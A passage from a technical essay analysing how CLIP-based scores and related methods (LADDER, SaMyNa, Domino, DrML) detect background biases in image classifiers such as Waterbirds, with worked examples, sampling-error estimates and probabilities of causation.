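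For example, the validation set has 933 landbirds, 467 on land and 466 on water. Suppose that the audited classifier correctly classifies about 99% of those on land and 80% of those on water, and that water raises CLIP's similarity by 4 points (0.04 in cosine terms). The classifier then makes about 5 errors on land and 93 on water. Water appears in 95% of the errors but only 45% of the correct predictions, a difference of 0.506 before rounding, so the score is 0.506 × 4, or about 2.0.

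The next table compares this case with three others, each with the same 933 landbirds and the same similarity difference of 4.

| Landbirds on water | Accuracy on land | Accuracy on water | Errors | Errors showing water | Correct images showing water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 80% | 98 | 95% | 45% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 99% | 80% | 18 | 51% | 4% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 10 | 95% | 49% | 1.8 |
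| 50% | 90% | 90% | 93 | 50% | 50% | 0.0 |

The score depends on the make-up of the errors and hardly at all on how many there are. In the second row, the backgrounds have the 95:5 split of the training data. The number of errors falls from 98 to 18, but the score barely changes. The classifier in the third row is excellent on both backgrounds and still gets 1.8, because nearly all of its few errors are on water. The classifier in the last row makes almost as many errors as the first but scores zero, because it does equally badly on both backgrounds.

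A little algebra shows why. Let $p$ be the share of the class that shows the attribute, $e_1$ and $e_0$ the error rates with and without it, and $E$ the overall error rate. Then

$$q_W-q_C=\frac{p(1-p)(e_1-e_0)}{E(1-E)}.$$

The score divides the gap between the two error rates by the overall error rate (the factor $1-E$ is close to 1 for an accurate classifier). Halving both error rates halves the numerator and denominator, so the score stays nearly the same. It depends mainly on the ratio between $e_1$ and $e_0$, which is about 20 in each of the first three rows.

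The second factor, $\mu_1-\mu_0$, makes it risky to compare scores between words. For landbirds, "ocean" scored 3.41 and "water" only 1.38. If the similarities for both words only reflected whether the background was a water scene, $q_W-q_C$ would be the same for both, and "ocean" would score higher only because its $\mu_1-\mu_0$ was larger. The classifier may instead do worse on oceans than on lakes, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. The caption-based accuracies, 44.4% for "ocean" and 80.0% for "lake", suggest the second, but the 44.4% could come from as few as nine images.

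The same factor affects any fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues used the words with scores above 1.0 to label the backgrounds of individual images. Even if all 94 misclassified landbirds had been on water, $q_W-q_C$ would have been only about 0.56. A word to which CLIP responds weakly, with a similarity difference of 1.5, could then score at most 0.84, so it would miss the threshold even though it described the background of every misclassified landbird.

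Real similarities also vary among images that show the same attribute. If the misclassified birds on water are smaller in the frame, more of the water is visible, which also raises the similarity to "water". The landbird score of −1.64 for "bird" gives some cause for concern, because it means that the misclassified landbirds had a lower CLIP similarity to "bird" than the correctly classified ones. Perhaps an ocean background lowers that similarity, or perhaps the misclassified birds were harder to see, which could have caused some of the errors directly.

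### Sampling error

A score is a difference between two averages, and the average over the errors often rests on few images. If similarities within each set have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the sets contain $n_W$ and $n_C$ images, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_W}+\frac{1}{n_C}} .$$

The COCO similarities in *Modest-Align* suggested a standard deviation of about 0.035, or 3.5 on the scale used here. For the classifier with 98 errors and 835 correct predictions, this gives a standard error of 0.37, so a score of 2.0 is clearly above zero. With 18 errors, the standard error is 0.83, and the score of 1.9 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.5. With 10 errors, it is 1.1, and a score of 1.8 could easily arise by chance. Adding more correctly classified images hardly reduces the standard error, because the $1/n_W$ term dominates it.

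By the same estimate, the scores in the real experiment have standard errors of about 0.4 for landbirds and 0.5 for waterbirds. The scores for "ocean" and "forest" are far outside the range expected by chance. Those for "prey" and "wild", at about 0.2, are indistinguishable from zero, and the score for "kite", at 0.67, may be too. Kim and colleagues list the scores without margins of error.

Testing many words makes chance findings more likely. If none of 20 words had a real link to the errors, and their scores varied independently, the highest score would still be nearly two standard errors above zero on average. For waterbirds that is about 0.9, not far below the 1.20 for "branch". Scores of related words tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this figure somewhat. But the candidate words come from the captions of the misclassified images. If several of those images happen to show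 a branch, "branch" is more likely both to become a candidate and to score well.

Two simple precautions would deal with most of this. One is to choose the words using half of the images and score them on the other half. The other is a permutation test, which shuffles the "wrong" and "correct" labels among the images of a class many times and records the highest score each time. A score that reflects a real difference should exceed nearly all of those maxima.

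If the validation set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, and the scores would be much less certain. If the classifier got half of those wrong and made no other errors on waterbirds, the standard error would be about 1.3. A score of about 2, like that of "forest", would then be weak evidence.

### Comparing two classifiers

If the score measured how strongly a classifier relies on the background, it should fall when training reduces that reliance. Kim and colleagues compared the ERM classifier with one trained by Group DRO. For landbirds, the score for "water" fell from 1.51 to 0.67. For waterbirds, "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. (The ERM values differ a little from the 1.38 and 2.12 in the complete lists of keywords.)

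Group DRO may have helped substantially with waterbirds even though the score for "forest" fell by only 0.30. As in the worked example, a classifier's accuracy on its worst background can rise from 80% to 98% while its score barely changes, provided its remaining errors still come mostly from that background. If 86.66% and 91.24% are the overall accuracies of the two classifiers, Group DRO cut the errors in the validation set from 160 to 105. The drop of 0.30 is also smaller than the standard error of either score, so it may not reflect any change in the make-up of the errors.

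The larger drop for "water" is better evidence of a change, but it is still uncertain because the Group DRO scores are based on fewer errors. The drop is consistent with errors being spread more evenly over the two backgrounds. This need not mean better accuracy on water, since the errors would also be more even if the classifier had become worse on land. The four group accuracies, which are available for Waterbirds, would show directly whether accuracy on water improved.

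Kim and colleagues made similar comparisons on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. "Drawing" scored 1.61 for a classifier with ordinary supervised training and 1.20 for MAE, a network that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. It scored 0.45 for CLIP, audited here as a classifier. They take the lower scores as signs that MAE and CLIP cope better with the change of style. They may well be right, but the scores show only that drawings made up a less distinctive part of those models' errors. Each model's accuracy on drawings would be stronger evidence.

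### How independent the validation is

Kim and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring words identify images that the classifier handles badly. Their main test ranks the images of a class by their CLIP similarity to a word and computes the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified image is more similar to the word than a randomly chosen misclassified one. For waterbirds, the AUROC was 0.29 for "bamboo", 0.25 for "forest" and 0.26 for "woods". It was near 0.5, the value expected by chance, for "species" (0.54) and "bird" (0.50).

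Over all the candidate words for waterbirds, the correlation between the CLIP score and this AUROC was −0.95. Kim and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how severe a bias is. Their appendix gives similar correlations of −0.98 for landbirds and −0.97 for blond celebrities. (The landbird figure also assigns inconsistent scores to some words. "Species" has −0.60 in one panel and 1.25 in another, and it is unclear which values went into the correlation.)

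Much of this agreement is built in. Both measures start from the same two lists of similarities, one for the misclassified images and one for the correct ones. The CLIP score compares the averages of the two lists, and the AUROC compares their ranks. If both lists follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, one measure determines the other:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

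where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=3.5$, the score of 2.85 for "bamboo" predicts an AUROC of 0.28, and the reported value is 0.29. The prediction for "forest" is 0.32 (reported 0.25), and for "bird" it is 0.51 (reported 0.50). So most of the pattern appears without any further information about the images.

A strong negative correlation would therefore be likely even if CLIP misinterpreted every word. Suppose CLIP matched "bamboo" to any green image, whether or not it showed bamboo. The word would still have a high score and a low AUROC if the misclassified images were greener than the correctly classified ones. The correlation does show that the differences in the averages are not due to a few extreme images. It cannot show that the words name what is in the images, or that the classifier does badly on images that contain those things.

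The caption-based subgroup accuracies are a more independent check. *Bias-to-Text* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, already used them. An image counts as a branch image only if ClipCap, a captioning model, mentions a branch in its caption, and this step doesn't use the similarities between images and words. The check is not fully independent of CLIP, because ClipCap builds its captions from CLIP's image embeddings.

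On this check the agreement is much weaker. The correlation between score and subgroup accuracy is −0.57 across the 20 landbird words and only −0.06 across the 20 waterbird words. A few rows have a large effect. Removing "species in flight" changes the landbird correlation to −0.81, and removing "great bird" and "area", which both have an accuracy of 0.0%, changes the waterbird correlation to −0.40. Each of those zeros may come from a single image, and many of the other percentages could also be based on few images. The 61.5% for "forest" is possible with 13 images and the 35.7% for "branch" with 14, so the difference may be due to chance.

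Some of the exceptions have likely explanations. "Species in flight" scored −0.92, almost the same as "species" at −0.97, although the classifier got fewer than half of the landbirds described by that phrase right. The word "species" may dominate the phrase's embedding. If so, the score contains little information about flight. "Flight" alone scored 0.23 and had an accuracy of 62.5%, well below the class average, so the classifier may really be weak on flying landbirds even though the score mostly doesn't reflect it.

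"Kite" is a similar case with more images. An accuracy of 64.6% requires at least 48 images, so the classifier's difficulty with them is probably real. Yet the word scored only 0.67, possibly because the captioning model sometimes mislabeled a flying bird as a kite. CLIP would then have detected no kite in the image, and the word would have scored low even though the caption marked a difficult group of images.

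Despite these exceptions, the classifier is generally less accurate on images associated with high-scoring words than on the class as a whole. Accuracy is 80.0% or lower for all ten landbird words with scores above 0.5, compared with 89.9% for the class. For the four waterbird words with scores above 1, it ranges from 35.7% to 62.5%, compared with 75.6% for the class. So a clearly high score is a fairly good sign that the classifier has trouble with the associated images. However, a low score is only weak evidence that it has no trouble, and the size of a high score doesn't reliably indicate how serious the trouble is.

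### Other evidence for the score

Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2, and found that the main keywords were reasonably stable across the four models. This makes it unlikely that "ocean" or "forest" scored highly because of a quirk of one model. However, all four models learned from similar images and captions and may share the same associations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. The similarity difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ also depends on the model, so a score of 2 may mean different things in different models.

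El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting B2T*, tried to reproduce the results with the released code and their own implementations. They confirmed that the method can identify whether a word represents a bias, and they tried it on a new dataset. They rejected the claim that the method can find labelling errors, because it failed to find relevant ones. The reproduction makes it less likely that the main results depend on a fault in the original code, but it does not make the two measures behind the −0.95 any more independent of each other.

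An experiment in the earlier version tests whether the sign of the score matters in practice. Kim and colleagues used CLIP as a zero-shot bird classifier and added background words to its phrases, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest". For each class, they averaged the text embeddings over many such backgrounds so that no single background would favour one class. Adding words with positive scores raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 61.7%, while adding words with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. The dataset's own background names, which are coarser, raised accuracy to only 53.7%.

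This result is more informative than the correlation with AUROC because it does not follow from the way the score is defined. However, the scores came from the errors of a ResNet-50, while the prompts changed the predictions of CLIP. The experiment suggests that the high-scoring words name backgrounds that matter for more than one model, but it does not establish that the ResNet-50 relied on them. El Kayouhi and colleagues could only partly confirm that such prompts help.

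## What water and boats in correctly classified images show

Kim and colleagues look for words that fit a class's misclassified images. Ghosh and colleagues instead use their method, LADDER, to look for what a class's correctly classified images have that the misclassified ones lack. For waterbirds, these features include boats, lakes and oceans, whereas Kim and colleagues found forests and branches.

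Chest X-rays show why it can help to examine correctly classified images instead of misclassified ones. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax) by draining the air around it through a tube in the chest. Most of the pneumothorax X-rays in a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health therefore show a tube, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. The cases it misses are mostly those without a tube. No ordinary word names the absence of a tube, and "no tube" would be as poor a probe as "not water". The correctly classified cases do show the tube, so a word can name the cue. The problem is smaller in Waterbirds, because images without water show a forest, which a word can also name.

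### The same score with its sign changed

With $C$ for a class's correct images and $W$ for its errors, as before, Ghosh and colleagues' reversed CLIP score for a word $w$ is

$$s_{\text{rev}}(w)=\bar{s}(C,w)-\bar{s}(W,w)=-s_{\text{CLIP}}(w).$$

Reversing a score's sign adds no information. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "forest" scored 2.12 for waterbirds, so its reversed score is −2.12, with the same standard error.

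The candidate words can differ, though. Kim and colleagues take theirs from captions of misclassified images, so a word for something that appears only in correctly classified images may never get a score. None of the ten waterbird words in the earlier table is a word for water. Ghosh and colleagues report high reversed scores for "ocean", "boat" and "lake" in the waterbird class, and similar results for the known cues in their other datasets.

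A high score for "boat" doesn't imply that boats affect the classifier's predictions. Suppose it recognises 95% of the waterbirds on water and 65% of those on land, that a fifth of the water scenes contain a boat, and that boats have no effect on its predictions. With equal numbers of waterbirds on water and on land, water appears in 59% of the correctly classified images and 13% of the misclassified ones, while boats appear in 12% and 2.5%. If CLIP's similarity rises by 4 points for water and by 10 for a boat, which is a more distinct object, "water" scores 1.9 and "boat" scores 0.9. Accuracy is 95% on images with boats and 78% on images without them, even though boats have no effect. Comparing only water scenes, with and without boats, removes this gap and requires no new images.

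### From the classifier's features to captions

The larger difference between the two methods is in how LADDER finds its attributes. An image network first turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer turns the features into a class. LADDER translates the audited classifier's features into CLIP's embedding space. If $\Phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ and $\Psi(x)$ for its CLIP embedding, the translation is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

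$$\pi(\Phi(x))=A^{\top}\Phi(x)+b .$$

Ghosh and colleagues choose $A$ and $b$ to make the mean squared distance between $\pi(\Phi(x))$ and $\Psi(x)$ as small as possible over the training images. They then take the difference between the average translated features of the two sets of validation images,

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\pi(\Phi(x))-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}\pi(\Phi(x)).$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so $\Delta$ is the matrix $A^{\top}$ applied to the difference in average features. LADDER ranks captions by the dot product of their CLIP text embeddings with $\Delta$, just as the earlier formula ranks words by $t_w\cdot(m_C-m_W)$. For photographs, BLIP, a captioning model, generates the captions, and LADDER keeps the top 200. For waterbirds, these include the caption about the gull on a dock with boats behind it.

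A language model then reads the captions and proposes attributes, with five test sentences for each. Its instructions omit words such as "water", "land" and "background" that would reveal the answer, but they require every response to name something the classifier is biased towards, which rules out a finding of no bias. For landbirds, the proposals included a bamboo forest and tree branches, but also the colour yellow. Yellow is more likely to be a feature of the birds than of the background, since warblers and goldfinches keep their colour when pasted onto a new scene.

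Ghosh and colleagues use the classifier's features instead of CLIP's image embeddings to focus on attributes that matter to the classifier. If the features contain no information about an attribute, the map should not be able to recover it. However, the features may contain information that the last layer ignores. LADDER's own repair of the classifier depends on this, because it retrains only the last layer.

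More seriously, the map can add information that the features lack. A classifier that uses only the bird computes the same features for a gull over the sea and in a bamboo forest. But 95% of waterbirds in the training images are on water, so the best linear prediction of a CLIP embedding from waterbird-like features includes a good deal of water. Correctly classified waterbirds have more waterbird-like features than misclassified ones, almost by definition, so $\Delta$ points towards "water". LADDER could then retrieve captions about lakes and boats even though the classifier ignores the background. The reversed CLIP score avoids this problem because it uses CLIP's own image embeddings.

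One of LADDER's test results suggests that the features did contain the background. Ghosh and colleagues checked the ten images that their method placed most firmly in the group that best matched waterbirds on land, and all ten showed waterbirds on land. If the features had contained only the bird, about half should have been on water. The chance of all ten being on land would then be roughly 1 in 1,000 for a single group, and less than 1 in 100 for the best of five groups.

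*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues more broadly that explanations from existing methods of this kind are usually disconnected from how the model reaches its predictions, and so may be inaccurate. It instead uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the class from them. This makes it possible to trace an error to a wrong concept without translation into CLIP's space, but the approach only works for classifiers built this way.

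### Accuracy with and without an attribute

To test each proposed attribute, LADDER splits the class into images that fit the test sentences and images that do not, then compares the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. Some of Ghosh and colleagues' results follow.

| Class | Attribute | Accuracy with it (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | bird flying | 97.3 | 68.6 |
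| Pneumothorax | chest tube | about 98 | 31 |
| Stethoscope | medical setting | 93.3 | 51.3 |
| Horizontal bar | playground | 82.7 | 61.4 |
| Ant | green leaves | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Ant | yellow flower | 69.8 | 62.4 |

The gaps are large, especially for chest tubes, though an earlier version of the paper gave 48.1% for X-rays without a tube. (The list for horizontal bars also contains "black ant", with nearly the same figures as in the list for ants, which looks like a copying error.)

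These accuracies are only indirect evidence that the classifier relies on water. LADDER determines whether an image has an attribute by comparing the test sentences with the classifier's translated features, and the classifier's last layer uses the same features to predict the class. If a classifier used only the bird, the images with the least "water" in their translated features would be those with the least waterbird-like features, and the classifier would get many of them wrong. There would then be a gap in accuracy even though the classifier didn't rely on water. Labeling tubes or backgrounds independently of the classifier would avoid this problem.

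LADDER's result for flying waterbirds illustrates the problem. A bird's pose comes from the original photograph and doesn't change with the background, so flying is not a background cue. The classifier of Kim and colleagues was no more accurate on waterbirds with "bird flying" in their captions than on waterbirds in general. The results may differ because the classifiers do, but also because LADDER's "flying" group contains many birds over open water, whose images resemble sentences about birds in flight. LADDER's earlier version reports almost the same accuracies for docks and boats as for flying, 97% with them and 68.8% without. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 69.1%. All three low figures may describe largely the same images, the waterbirds on land.

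The flower result is also the opposite of the earlier evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "flower" fitted the misclassified ant images better than the correctly classified ones, but in LADDER's test the classifier was more accurate on ants with yellow flowers. Whether an attribute is linked to more or fewer errors can depend on the classifier and on how one decides which images show the attribute.

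### Three explanations for water among correct images

In an ordinary collection of photographs, a high "water" score for the boats that a classifier gets right has at least three possible explanations. The classifier may use water as a sign of a boat. People may take most of their boat pictures on the water, so that any large set of them shows plenty of it. Or pictures taken on the water may be easier to classify for another reason. For example, a boat under sail is in full view, while a boat ashore may be under a tarpaulin or behind a fence.

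Subtracting the average similarity of the misclassified images corrects for how common water is in boat images. If the classifier is equally accurate with and without water, the expected score is zero, even though the average similarity of the correct images alone would be high. One variant of LADDER lacks this correction because it has LLaVA, an image-and-text model, describe only the correctly classified images and passes those descriptions to the language model. For boats, the descriptions would mention water even if the classifier ignored it.

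Subtracting the "water" similarity of misclassified images from that of correctly classified ones does not show whether a classifier relies on water if boats are easier to recognize there. Tarpaulins and fences would hide some boats ashore and cause more errors, so water would be more common among the correctly classified images and "water" would get a positive score. A classifier that looked only at boats would therefore get the same score as one that relied on the sea.

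In the Waterbirds validation set, half of each class is on water, so the high score can't come from waterbirds being on water more often. The way the images were made also rules out most other reasons why pictures on water might be easier to classify. As long as the makers ignored the individual bird when they chose a scene to paste it onto, the birds on water are no larger, sharper or less hidden on average than those on land, except by chance. An ordinary set of boat photographs isn't balanced in this way, and its backgrounds aren't chosen independently of the boats.

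Even when birds are pasted onto backgrounds, a scene can lower accuracy by making the bird hard to see, as when a brown duck blends into bamboo stalks. The background would then cause the error even if the classifier had not learned to associate forests with landbirds. But if poor visibility were the only cause, forests should lower accuracy for landbirds too. In Kim and colleagues' scores, forest words are instead associated with errors on waterbirds, and ocean words with errors on landbirds. A classifier that uses the background as evidence for the class would produce this reversal.

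The same check is possible with natural photographs, though it is weaker. If a classifier uses water as a sign of boats, it should mislabel cars as boats more often beside a harbour than on a road. Cars beside a harbour might also differ from cars elsewhere in other ways, but the reasons boats ashore are harder to recognise are unlikely to apply to them. Higher accuracy on boats and lower accuracy on cars near a harbour are therefore better evidence together than either result alone that the classifier relies on water.

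### How many correct answers depend on the water

Even if the classifier relies on water, it would correctly classify many waterbirds on water without that cue. A high score describes a set of images and is weak evidence of why the classifier got a particular gull right. With two assumptions, we can use the accuracies to calculate the proportion of correct answers that depended on the water.

Take 1,000 waterbirds on water, of which the classifier gets 95%, or 950, right. On land its accuracy is 65%. If the backgrounds are independent of the birds, then about 650 of these same 1,000 birds would have been classified correctly on land. Suppose also that water never hurts, meaning that a waterbird recognised on land is always recognised on water. The 650 are then all among the 950, and the other 300 correct answers needed the water. The proportion is

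$$\frac{0.95-0.65}{0.95}\approx 0.316,$$

or about 32% of the correct images on water. The other 68% would have been right anyway.

This formula comes from the literature on probabilities of causation. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, when both in fact occurred. If $y$ is a correct answer, $x$ is water behind the bird and $x'$ is land, then under the two assumptions it equals

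$$PN=\frac{P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')}{P(y\mid x)} .$$

Tian and Pearl use "exogeneity" for the independence assumption and "monotonicity" for the assumption that water never hurts classification. The definitions build on Pearl's work from 1999, and epidemiologists already used names such as "attributable fraction" for the fraction. Tian and Pearl object to such names because the fraction is purely statistical and measures attribution only under the causal assumptions.

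The assumption that water never hurts may be slightly wrong, since a white gull could get lost in the foam. Without it, Tian and Pearl obtain a range:

$$\frac{\max[0,\,P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')]}{P(y\mid x)}\;\le\; PN\;\le\;\frac{\min[P(y\mid x),\,1-P(y\mid x')]}{P(y\mid x)} .$$

Here the range is 31.6% to 36.8%. The upper limit applies if none of the 350 birds that the classifier would miss on land are among the 50 it misses on water. The range is narrow because the classifier makes few errors on water.

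The independence assumption matters much more. Suppose the classifier again recognises 95% of boats photographed with water and 65% of those without, but the boats without water are ashore under tarpaulins, which makes them harder to recognise. If the boats from the water pictures were moved ashore and left uncovered, the classifier would recognise 85% of them. Assuming water never stops the classifier from recognising a boat, the proportion of its correct answers on the water pictures that depended on water is (0.95 − 0.85)/0.95, or about 11%. The simple formula gives 32% because it uses the 65% accuracy on covered boats instead of the 85%. Tian and Pearl give a correction for such cases, but it requires $P(y_{x'})$, the accuracy on all the boats if none were shown with water, which can't be estimated from the original photographs.

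This is why it would be a mistake to put LADDER's accuracies for chest tubes into the formula. The result, (0.98 − 0.31)/0.98 or about 68%, would not measure the effect of the tube alone. Patients with a tube have already been diagnosed and treated, and their lungs may look different from those of patients without one. The groups also come from the classifier's own features.

Waterbirds is a better case. In *Say My Name*, Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 95.7% of the test images where the background matched the bird and 47.1% of those where it did not. The two groups are comparable because the test set is balanced. By the formula, between 51% and 55% of the correct answers on matching backgrounds depended on the match. About 78% of the test birds are landbirds, so this range mostly describes landbirds on land.

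Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk, since the probability of necessity is then above one half. This classifier's ratio of accuracies is 2.03, just above that threshold. In the example with 95% and 65%, the ratio is 1.46, so the classifier would probably have been right about a randomly chosen correct image on water even without the water. The proportion does not show which images the classifier got right only because of the water. But a trained classifier has one answer for each picture, so one can paste any gull onto land and see whether the answer changes, whereas in medicine nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

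If the question is about a training procedure instead of one trained classifier, each image has a probability of being classified correctly on each background, because training again with a different random start may change the answer. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the theory to cases like this. It replaces the assumption that water never hurts with the assumption that water never lowers the probability of a correct answer, and derives bounds from that. For example, suppose every waterbird has a 95% chance of a correct answer on water and a 65% chance on land, and the answers on the two backgrounds come from independent training runs. Then 35% of the correct answers on water would be paired with a wrong answer on land, slightly more than the 32% for a fixed classifier.

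### When there are few errors

The reversed score is as uncertain as the original one when there are few errors or when the validation set has the same correlation as the training data. LADDER's search for attributes is also less reliable in these cases, because it compares many captions with $\Delta$. With only a dozen errors, the direction $\Delta$ could easily reflect the peculiarities of a few photographs.

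Using the training images instead provides more examples, but a large network eventually classifies them all correctly. Ghosh and colleagues' method, FACTS, addresses this by training a new model with strong regularisation, so that it relies more on spurious cues, and then looking for groups of images on which it fails. However, these are the new model's failures, and the audited classifier may rely on the cue much less.

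Ciranni and colleagues use the training images before the network has fitted them. Their method, SaMyNa, measures how confident the classifier is in each error by subtracting its probability for the true class from its probability for the class it chose. If the classifier gives a gull a probability of 0.9 of being a landbird and 0.1 of being a waterbird, the gap is 0.8. SaMyNa averages this gap over all misclassified training images after each epoch (a pass through the training data) and selects the epoch with the highest average.

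On Waterbirds, the selected epoch was the sixth of ten. By then, the classifier gave clearly different probabilities to waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and it misclassified many of those on land with high confidence. By the tenth epoch, that peak of errors had disappeared. A possible weakness of the selection is that the average ignores the number of errors. An epoch with two very confident errors, perhaps both from wrong labels, would be selected over one with fifty slightly less confident errors. The selected network may also rely less on the bird than the fully trained network does.

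SaMyNa also changes which images it compares. For waterbirds, it pools the correctly classified waterbirds with the landbirds that the classifier misclassifies as waterbirds. The two sets should share whatever the classifier treats as a sign of a waterbird. SaMyNa describes the images with a captioning model, averages the caption embeddings within each set, and takes the midpoint of the two averages, so the errors have the same weight as the correct images even if there are far fewer of them. It then subtracts the average over all classes to remove what the whole dataset has in common.

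With two classes, a little algebra shows how this relates to the earlier scores. If $\bar{e}$ is an average caption embedding, with $w$ for waterbirds, $l$ for landbirds, and $C$ and $W$ for correct and misclassified, the final vector for the waterbird class is

$$E^{*}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left[(\bar{e}_{w,C}-\bar{e}_{w,W})+(\bar{e}_{l,W}-\bar{e}_{l,C})\right].$$

The first difference, correct minus misclassified waterbirds, is LADDER's comparison. The second, misclassified minus correct landbirds, is Kim and colleagues' comparison. SaMyNa adds the two, so it uses errors from both classes to look for the same cue. Each difference compares birds of the same type, so words that describe a typical waterbird or landbird should largely cancel, leaving the background.

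A keyword's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $E^{*}$. Both embeddings come from Sentence-BERT, a text-only model, so there is no modality gap between images and texts. For waterbirds, Ciranni and colleagues found "sea" (0.55), "ocean" (0.54), "beach" (0.43), "water" (0.32) and "boat" (0.29), and for landbirds "tree" (0.37) and "forest" (0.36). With five other text models, the keywords still included sea and tree words or closely related ones, although the order and scores varied.

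With two classes, the vector for landbirds is the vector for waterbirds with the opposite sign. In one of Ciranni and colleagues' runs, "sea" scored 0.53 for waterbirds and −0.53 for landbirds. The scores for "sea" and "tree" therefore measure how closely two words match one contrast, not two separate biases. This weakens the paper's suggestion that "sea" may score higher than "tree" because the classifier is more biased towards the sea. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of $E^{*}$, so a small but consistent difference between the sets could give "sea" as high a score as a large one.

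In a control experiment, Ciranni and colleagues balanced Waterbirds to remove the link between bird type and background. The scores fell sharply, which is somewhat reassuring, but "seagull", "coastal" and "sea" still had mild links to waterbirds. They think the classifier still learned these features because they are easy to learn. The links could instead come from the captioning model, if it tends to label any bird over water a seagull, or from chance, since the set of errors is small.

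Pooling also does not separate spurious cues from features that belong to the class. In photographs that a classifier often confused, SaMyNa linked the class "nail" to words such as "metal" and "rusted", which describe nails quite well. The researchers looked at the pictures and concluded that the classifier was probably mixing up nails and mushrooms, which both have a thin stem and a wider top.

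## Where the words to be tested come from

These scores only rank words that a person or a program has already proposed, so if neither proposes "boat", no score will link boats to the classifier's errors. The words can come from a list fixed in advance, captions of the images, a language model, or people who look at the images.

### Lists fixed in advance

Early methods compared errors with a ready-made list of phrases. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clusters the validation images by their CLIP embeddings and favours clusters whose images also share a true class and a predicted class. For each cluster with many errors, it averages the image embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with this difference.

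This is nearly the CLIP score. Suppose a cluster contains exactly the misclassified images of one class. If $E$ is the error rate for that class, the average embedding of the class is $m=E\,m_W+(1-E)\,m_C$, and so

$$t_w\cdot(m_W-m)=(1-E)\,t_w\cdot(m_W-m_C)=(1-E)\,s_{\text{CLIP}}(w).$$

The factor $1-E$ is the same for every word, so the two methods would rank any given list in the same order. They differ in the clustering and the list. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues used "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, so a two-word phrase such as "bamboo forest" could not come up.

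They tested Domino on many classifiers with a known weak group. When the weakness came from a correlation they had planted in natural images, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases and in the top ten in 55.4%. That is impressive for a choice among thousands of phrases, but the top ten still lacked the right word almost half the time. Some suggestions are also odd. Lee and colleagues mention a report that Domino described a bird classifier's errors with the word "mammoth". On planted correlations, simply grouping the images by true and predicted class, which is close to what Kim and colleagues do, found the weak groups more accurately than Domino's clustering.

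Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a direction in CLIP's embedding space instead of clusters. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the audited classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. They then subtract the embedding of a generic caption from that of each candidate caption, so that "a photo of a person with a moustache" minus "a photo of a person" roughly represents the moustache. Finally, they rank the captions by how well the resulting embeddings align with the direction from correctly classified images to misclassified ones.

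One test used 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. In each class, most of the training images of one subclass were removed, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption for that subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes, but the only candidates were the five subclass names, so guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time.

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, a method that tests a classifier on sentences instead of images. The classifier must take CLIP embeddings as input, so that text embeddings can replace image embeddings. A person lists the attributes to test, and DrML combines them into sentences, for example with and without "on the ocean". It measures how much each attribute changes the predicted probability of a class on average. On Waterbirds, "ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by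 0.31 and "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19.

This is closer to a test of reliance than a CLIP score is, because it changes one attribute and records the classifier's output, although it does so only for text. But the four places that Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues report as most influential are the four kinds of scene that the dataset's makers used to build it. Those scenes were already on the list of words, and the method could not have identified docks or boats unless someone had added them too.

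Kim and colleagues object that a predefined vocabulary limits a method to biases people already know. This objection applies more to DrML than to Domino, whose 10,000 words cover many things nobody had thought of. But many words in a list that long have nothing to do with the images and can still score well by chance.

### Keywords from captions

Kim and colleagues take their candidate words from captions of the misclassified images. A captioning model, ClipCap by default, describes each image. YAKE, a keyword-extraction program, then selects up to 20 keywords of at most three words each from the captions and drops near-duplicates. Counting frequent words instead produced much the same main keywords, along with fillers such as "one" and "saw".

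The captioning model matters more. Kim and colleagues ran five of them on the same task, and these are some of the keywords they got for landbirds:

| Keyword | ClipCap | BLIP | CoCa | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ocean | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| boat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| lake | yes | no | no | no | no |

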